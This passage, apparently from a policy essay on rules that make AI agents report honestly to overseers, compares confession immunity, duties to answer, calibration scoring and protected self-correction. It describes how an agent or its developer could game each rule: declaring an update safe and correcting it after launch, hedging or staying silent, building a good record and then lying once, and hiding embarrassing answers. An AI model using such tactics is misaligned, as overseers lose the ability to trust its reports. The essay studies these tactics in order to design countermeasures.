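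A law could easily undo this work. If prosecutors can use an agent's confession as proof that its developer broke a strict rule, the developer will want an agent that doesn't confess. Any protection for confessions therefore has to cover the developer, who decides how to train the agent.

Immunity for corrections can be abused, as defenders of a strict rule would point out. An agent might declare an update safe on Monday, in time for a launch, and correct itself on Tuesday. A lawmaker could exclude deliberate falsehoods, but the rule would then depend on intent again. A simpler rule would protect a correction only if it arrives before anyone has relied on the original report, and timestamps can usually show whether it did. A developer might also have its agent confess to everything, much as banks that fear penalties report too many transactions, so overseers would need to count baseless confessions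 as errors.

Evans and colleagues suggest a related test. They doubt that any system can avoid falsehoods on every input, but think it might be feasible to require that a system never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. An evaluator could look for false answers, ask follow-up questions about them, and fail any system that defended its error against the evidence.

### How the designs fit together

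These rules work better in combination, because each covers cases that another misses. An overseer could set the questions, accept either a probability or an explained "unknown", and score the answers over hundreds of reports. Large penalties for individual statements would apply only when the agent's own records contradicted them, and would shrink if the agent corrected itself before anyone relied on the statement. The agent would then gain nothing from most evasion, and honest mistakes would be penalized only lightly. The combination would help least with rare events and with questions whose answers nobody ever learns, where a strict rule would also struggle because nobody could prove a breach.

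| Design | What it requires | Evasion it discourages | How a developer could game it | Reply from a strict rule's defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault and severity | Reasonable care, especially over serious claims | Little by itself, though honest mistakes no longer make silence safer | Hedge, or stay silent | Good faith is hard to disprove |
| Duty to answer | A specific answer or a checkable reason for having none | Refusal, vagueness and omission | Avoid learning awkward facts, or volunteer nothing beyond the questions | Someone must judge what is too vague |
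| Probabilities scored over many reports | Stated confidence that matches the evidence | Defensive hedges, and silence if it is scored | Build a good record, then lie once | Calibration can hide selective lies |
| Error rate with minimum coverage | Few false answers and few silences | Widespread abstention | Add obvious truths, or withhold the most embarrassing answers | Thresholds invite disputes and permit some deliberate lies |
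| Protected self-correction | A full correction before anyone relies on the report | Concealment of earlier mistakes | Mislead first and correct later, or confess to everything | Immunity can be abused |
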